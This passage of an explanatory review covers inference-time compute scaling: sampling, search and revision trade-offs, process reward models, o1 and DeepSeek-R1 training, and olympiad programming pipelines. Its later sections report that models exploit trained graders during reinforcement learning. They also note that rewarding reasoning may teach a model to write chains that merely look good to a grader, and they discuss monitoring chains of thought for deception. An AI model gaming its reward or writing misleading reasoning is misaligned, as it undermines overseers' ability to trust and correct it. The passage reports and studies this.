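Sorting by pass@1 requires an answer key, which a deployed system lacks. The team therefore also sorted the questions by the PRM's average score, with similar results, although some of the gain in search disappeared at larger budgets. But this version used the same 2,048 samples per question, 128 times the 16 in the search result, and the team did not count them in the budget. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this much sampling would be a problem in practice and suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly. The fourfold saving therefore assumes that estimating difficulty takes no compute.

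### The exchange rate with pretraining

A larger model costs more to train and more to run. Suppose a small model has P parameters, trains on T tokens and generates G tokens over its working life. By the usual approximations, pretraining takes 6PT FLOPs and inference takes 2PG. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data, multiplies both costs by M. If the small model may use the same total, it can multiply its inference compute by a factor c, where

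6PT + c × 2PG = M × (6PT + 2PG).

Writing R for G/T, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, and solving for c gives

c = M + 3(M − 1)/R.

Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times larger at three values of R:

| R | Small model's inference compute, as a multiple of a single attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The compute saved on pretraining is fixed, so the more questions a model answers, the less of it is available for each one. In a heavily used service, the saving adds little per question, and c falls towards M. The conference version of *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also counts the compute for running the verifier, which doubles the compute for inference. The same three multiples then correspond to R = 0.08, 0.40 and 11.

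With revisions, the small model beat the large one on easy questions at all three values of R. On medium questions it won at the two lower values and lost at the highest, and on hard questions it won only at the lowest. In relative terms, its accuracy ranged from 27.8% above the large model's (medium questions, lowest R) to 37.2% below (hard questions, highest R). With search, the range was from 19.1% above to 52.9% below. Extra inference helped very little on the most difficult problems, where pretraining was the better use of compute. A popular commercial model generates far more tokens than it was trained on, so its R is high, and the small model did worst at high R.

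Several choices in the comparison favour the small model. The large model made only one greedy attempt per question. At R = 0.16, inference makes up only about 5% of the large model's total compute, so voting over five samples per question would have increased that total by about a fifth. The team also increased only the number of parameters and kept the training data fixed, although splitting the extra compute between the two might have produced a better large model. The small model's strategy in this comparison also relied on difficulty levels derived from the answer key.

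### Other models and other graders

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *SETS*, point out that Snell and colleagues tested one model on one benchmark. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with seven PRMs. They confirmed that the best method varies with problem difficulty and found that it also depends on the model and the PRM. Below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N worked best at every level of difficulty.

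When Math-Shepherd's PRM guided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, search did worse than majority voting. With newer PRMs from Skywork and Qwen, search kept improving as the budget grew. A PRM that misjudges a model's solutions does more damage in a search, because the search can discard a good solution after one step. The choice of PRM also affects how many tokens a search generates. With the same model and number of samples, a search using one PRM generated nearly twice as many tokens as a search using another, probably because the first PRM had been trained on longer solutions.

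Liu and colleagues also measured difficulty differently. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 76% of the MATH problems in more than 80% of attempts, so dividing the problems into five equal groups would have put many easy ones in the "harder" groups. They used fixed cutoffs instead, and called a problem hard if the model solved it less than 10% of the time.

The result in their title comes from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. With 512 samples per problem it scored 72.2% on MATH, compared with 71.4% for a single attempt by the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition it solved three, and the large model solved seven. On MATH, inference-time compute helped the weakest models most:

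| Model | Single attempt | Majority voting | Best strategy with a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

A process reward model (PRM) can be much larger than the model it guides. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter PRM and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. On AIME, it reached only 36.7% even with the larger PRM, while a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 63.3% in a single attempt.

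In *SETS*, a model draws several samples, checks each one, rewrites those it judges wrong, and takes a vote over the results, so the method needs no trained grader or trained revision model. The model stops revising an answer once it judges it correct, which leaves fewer chances to make a correct answer wrong. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10.9% over the alternatives on planning, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They attribute the gains to newer models' better ability to check their own answers.

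Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models, most of them trained for long reasoning, on AIME and on GPQA's science questions. No single strategy was best everywhere. Shorter chains of thought were more often correct for DeepSeek-R1 on both easy and hard problems, while longer ones did better for Qwen3-32B on hard problems. They still recommend majority voting for every type of model and level of difficulty when compute is plentiful. When compute is limited, they recommend either a single ordinary answer or the first of several parallel samples to finish, depending on the model.

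This only partly conflicts with difficulty-based allocation, because Agarwal and colleagues did not test PRMs or trained revision. Their beam search kept the continuations to which the model assigned the highest probability, and widening the beam left accuracy flat or lowered it. This shows that a model's own probabilities are a poor guide for search, but not how well a good PRM would work on the same models.

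### Costs that FLOPs leave out

The exchange rate counts only arithmetic, but a processor also spends time moving data. To generate each token, it reads stored information about all the earlier ones, and long chains of thought and many parallel samples increase the amount it has to read. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts memory access as well as arithmetic and concludes that earlier work had "significantly overestimated" small models. In its analysis of models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, extra inference compute is more effective for models above about 14 billion parameters than for smaller ones.

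Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured delay and cost per token on real processors in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* Running a 14-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of one made it only 1.7 times faster on average, and made a 1.5-billion-parameter model slower. These results are preliminary and cover two families of models on one benchmark. Delay also matters when choosing between revision and sampling. Snell and colleagues counted 64 samples and 64 revisions as equal, but a system can draw the samples all at once, while it must write the revisions one after another.

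### Cheaper ways to plan

Later methods try to avoid the 2,048 samples. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, train a small classifier to predict how many samples to draw for each question. They first measure how accuracy on training questions rises with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 votes. They then assign each question the number that maximizes accuracy minus a penalty per sample, and adjust the penalty until the average number of samples fits the budget. The classifier learns to predict these numbers from features such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty in one quick pass.

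The method improved accuracy on MATH by up to 12.8% in relative terms, from 49.1% to 55.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the baseline took a vote over two samples for every question, which on average is no more accurate than using one sample. Assigning sample counts at random gave 51.5% with slightly more compute than the classifier used, so choosing which questions got more samples added about four points.

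A plan also has to allow for verifiers that make mistakes, which cap what more samples can achieve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) estimates this cap from a small set of tasks with known answers. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system returns a random accepted answer from N samples, it succeeds with probability

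(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which extra samples do not change. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, extends the formula to tasks of varying difficulty and to models and judges that make the same mistakes. It then chooses which models to sample, how often to sample them, and how much of the budget to use for checking.

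On tasks it had not seen, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, though the best variant differed between settings. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets did not cover even one of its samples. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one, each from a judge picked at random from eight language models, gained up to 4.8 points on GPQA but did not help on MATH, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of software-engineering tasks, rejecting doubtful edits lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt, because the verifier rejected some correct edits and the agent could not propose another.

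## OpenAI's o1: training the model to use the extra computation

In sampling, search and revision, a program outside the language model allocates the extra compute. OpenAI trained o1 to use that compute within one long chain of thought, and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes the new ability to large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) on the chain of thought. In training, the model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. Two charts showed accuracy on AIME rising with the compute used for RL and with the compute used for answering. Both compute axes were logarithmic, so each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of percentage points.

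OpenAI did not disclose the reward, the training problems or the size of the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI also fixed the amount of thinking in advance and published no figures on efficiency. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on abstract puzzles, tested o1-preview within a day of its release. The model solved 21.2% of the public puzzles, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for Sonnet.

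The logarithmic curve is weak evidence about o1's method, because Ryan Greenblatt had already found the same kind of curve with GPT-4o on ARC Prize's puzzles. He had the model write up to 2,048 programs per puzzle and checked each one against the puzzle's worked examples.

OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME exams, which have 15 problems each, separate the effect of training from the effect of sampling:

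| Model and method | Average problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 12% |
| o1, one sample | 11.1 | 74% |
| o1, majority vote of 64 samples | 12.5 | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 samples by a learned scorer | 13.9 | 93% |

The largest gain was the 62 points between GPT-4o and a single sample of o1. Voting added another nine points and the learned scorer ten more, so a trained verifier still helped a model that had learned to check its own work. Voting helped GPT-4o less. In the announcement's appendix, GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one attempt, a little below the 12% in the main text, and 13.4% with a vote of 64.

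### Shared roots with the 2024 papers

OpenAI had been working on reasoning for years before the 2024 research on inference-time compute, so o1 was not the culmination of that research. *Large Language Monkeys* appeared in July and the study by Snell and colleagues in August, only weeks before o1's release. In an October 2024 talk, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo said he had joined the company in 2021 to work on reasoning, and showed his slides from that time. One slide gave a problem in which a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think first, it worked through the steps and reached 322.

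The o1 project and the 2024 papers both draw on OpenAI's earlier research on verifiers. Four of the 21 "foundational contributors" in OpenAI's credits for o1 co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*: Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Ilya Sutskever and Karl Cobbe. Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 research overall, and Lukasz Kaiser co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K. In *Jakub and Szymon*, Altman credits the initial ideas behind the reasoning breakthrough to Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, together with "Ilya and Lukasz".

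*Let's Verify Step by Step* deliberately left out training the generator with RL, which it called "a natural next step". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said his group had built several special-purpose systems for mathematics, and that a model trained with the new method then outscored them all. In its chains of thought, the model would write that a step was wrong, go back, and try another path, which he had stopped expecting from a language model. His colleague Noam Brown said the team had long discussed how to produce this behaviour, and that it emerged when they let the model think for longer.

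None of this shows that o1 learned from step labels. The same people could have tried process rewards and dropped them.

### Guesses about the method

Late in 2024, Rush and Ritter's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* collected the public clues about o1 and set out four possible explanations. One borrows from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself.

| Hypothesis | How the model would be trained | For | Against |
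|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on those that reach a correct answer | Simple, with good results in earlier work | No evidence that it teaches correction or planning |
| Process rewards | Use step scores to guide the sampling, then train on the successes | Guidance during a solution is known to help | Generator and grader must merge into one chain of thought |
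| Search, as in AlphaZero | Search over steps, train the model and its guide on the results, and repeat | A major success in games | Complex and costly, and OpenAI's comments pointed away from it |
| Learning to correct | Find corrections to failed chains and train on the whole sequence | Teaches correction within a single model | Complex training and little evidence |

The revision model of Snell and colleagues is a small example of learning to correct.

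Many early readers assumed that o1 searched while answering. The newsletter Interconnects first published a guess that OpenAI had used process rewards in training and a shallow search at inference. By December its position had changed, and its article *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argues that RL on checkable outcomes could explain everything, without a search through a tree of alternatives at any stage.

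The chart of accuracy against thinking time had looked like evidence for search, because it seemed to require a setting that controls the compute. Interconnects proposed that OpenAI could have drawn it more simply, by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by length, and plotting the accuracy of each group. There was also some experimental evidence that o1 might not need search. When the Interconnects author's team ran outcome-only RL for unusually long on their own model, Tülu 3, it began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that". Interconnects still suspected that OpenAI had used other language models to find errors in failed chains and supply better continuations.

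### DeepSeek-R1

The strongest evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model comparable to o1 and its training method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with R1-Zero, an experimental model that the team trained by RL directly from a base model, with no example solutions to imitate.

For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A fixed rule compares a mathematical answer with the known result, or runs a program against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, checks that the model has put its reasoning between the required markers. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then turns each answer's reward r into an advantage:

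A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, ignoring the format reward. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, so it learns only from problems that it solves some of the time.

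R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and it reconsidered its own steps more often, even though this reward had no term for length, checking or backtracking. Its single-sample accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote over 16 samples reached 86.7%. The finished R1, which the team also trained on examples of readable reasoning and on general tasks, scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

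DeepSeek's team chose fixed rules because they had seen models exploit trained graders during large-scale RL. They also tried process reward models (PRMs) and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, a "step" is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human ones don't scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining it takes a lot of resources. The team agreed that PRMs are good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but found the benefit in RL didn't justify the extra compute. That is compatible with the 78.2% in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, where the generator never trained against its grader.

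Tree search failed for other reasons. A chess position allows a limited number of moves, whereas a text can continue in exponentially many ways. When the team capped how far each branch could extend, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on a second model to estimate the value of each partial answer. That model was hard to train well enough for the two models to keep improving each other.

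DeepSeek's report adds that these failures do not prove the methods cannot work, and others soon tried again. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into RL training, extending each branch 256 tokens at a time. Longer extensions left the tree with fewer branches and made it less likely to contain a correct solution.

R1 shows that outcome rewards are enough to produce a model like o1, but not that OpenAI used them. To rule out the possibility that its base model had picked up long reasoning from o1's outputs on the web, DeepSeek applied the same kind of RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released the month before o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

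The report also compares long reasoning with repeated sampling. On a set of competition problems, a vote over 16 samples from GPT-4o used more tokens than one answer from R1 and barely improved GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples cannot build on each other, whereas a long chain of thought can return to an earlier mistake. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that this is the cause. Sampling still helped R1. At least one of 64 samples was correct on 90.0% of the AIME problems, and voting raised its accuracy to 86.7%.

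### The programming olympiad

OpenAI made a closer comparison between hand-built selection and trained reasoning. In 2024 it entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), under the same conditions as the human contestants. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system chose what to submit:

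1. The model, an o1 with further RL on programming, wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote generators for 256 random test inputs, and validators to check that the inputs obeyed the rules. An input needed the approval of at least 75% of the validators.
3. The system ran every program on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one cluster.
4. It scored the clusters using a learned scorer, the public tests and the generated tests, and lowered a cluster's score each time it submitted a program from it.
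5. It submitted programs from the best clusters in turn, starting with the hardest subtasks, and moved on when a subtask was solved.

The team tuned the scoring weights by simulating earlier olympiads. Later they tested a checkpoint of o3, o1's successor, on the same six problems. The model received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs for it, and the team submitted the 50 that had taken the most compute to generate.

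| System | Choice of submissions | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Clustering and ranking | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most compute used | 50 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The pool of programs o1-ioi generated was good enough for gold, but selection again fell short of coverage. The elaborate pipeline scored only 57 points more than random choice, while unlimited submissions scored roughly 206 more.

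o3 did some of the pipeline's work within its chain of thought. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a simple but slow program and compared its outputs with those of the faster solution. OpenAI concludes that such learned strategies replaced the hand-built ones. That is a fair conclusion about the clustering, but o3 also had much more training compute, and OpenAI still had to choose 50 programs from 1,024. Without a score for 50 random o3 programs, it is unclear how much the simple rule for choosing them contributed.

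### Where outside sampling survives

The rule does not carry over to every model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (October 2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues presented NVIDIA's GenCluster, which they tested on the 2025 olympiad with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. When they chose the programs with the longest reasoning from 5,000 per subtask, they scored 277.36 points, less than the 300.10 they scored by choosing at random.

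GenCluster scored 446.75, enough for gold. Like o1-ioi's pipeline, it groups programs by their outputs. It then runs a tournament in which the program with the longest reasoning represents each cluster, and the language model judges ten random pairings per cluster. Most of the gain came from the tournament, since ranking clusters by size was no better than random choice. The score rose steadily from 332.27 with 50 samples per subtask as the number of samples grew, but the gap between it and the score from the best possible selection also widened.

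Feedback from the contest's judge can narrow that gap. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) split the 50 submissions into five rounds of ten. After each round, the model receives its programs' scores on every subtask and writes up to 200 new candidates. This raised their larger model's average score on the 2025 problems from 343.9 after one round to 502.0 after five. A version adapted to the contest scored 535.4 in an unofficial run on the 2026 problems, above the best human score of 498.27. Every model here already reasons at length, so the gains from outside sampling add to those from trained reasoning.

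In formal mathematics, a proof checker can serve as the verifier. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that Rush and Ritter discuss, searches over possible proof steps in Lean. This search is outside the language model but also supplies training data for it, because each proof that AlphaProof finds and verifies reinforces the model and helps it with harder problems.

### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI showed o1's users a summary of the chain of thought and hid the original, citing user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. If the chain is legible and faithful to how the model reaches its answer, developers can read it for signs of problems such as an attempt to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that this requires letting the model express its reasoning unaltered, so the company "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". Without that training, the chain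 may contain objectionable material, which is a reason not to show it to users. Brown compared hiding the chain to keeping a model's weights private.

This is close to the opposite of the 2023 argument for process supervision, which favored rewarding reasoning that people approve of. Rewarding the steps may improve the reasoning, but it may also teach the model to write steps that look good to the grader, which would make the chain less useful as evidence. OpenAI did not fully follow its own position. In the same announcement, it says it taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and credits this with making the model better at resisting attempts to get around the rules.

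DeepSeek, by contrast, applied its helpfulness reward for R1 only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but applied its safety reward to the reasoning too. R1's reasoning still contained unsafe material that its answers left out. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, R1 without an outside filter scored 58.0 out of 100 for safety when evaluators saw only the answer, and 35.0 when they also saw the chain of thought. Many of its failures involved copyright, such as reproducing song lyrics.

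Training a model to reason legibly can also reduce its performance. R1-Zero, rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. A developer who cares only about scores therefore has a reason to let the chain of thought become harder to follow. Even a readable chain can be unfaithful, omitting what determined the answer. OpenAI's system card for o1 describes research on monitoring chains of thought for deception as ongoing.

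### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, set a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that inference scaling weakens such rules. The AIME results illustrate the problem, since o1's score rose from 74% to 93% with 1,000 samples and a scorer, without any more training compute. A developer could also train a model below the threshold and use more compute for each answer.

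That strategy has limits. Snell and colleagues found that on the hardest questions, extra inference compute was a poor substitute for pretraining. RL takes place during training, so a rule on training compute can include it. DeepSeek's first attempts at RL, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve AIME results, and the team saw gains only after moving to larger models. Training compute still determines much of what a model can do, but the model's ability now also varies with inference compute. A safety test result therefore holds only for the amount of inference compute that the testers allowed.
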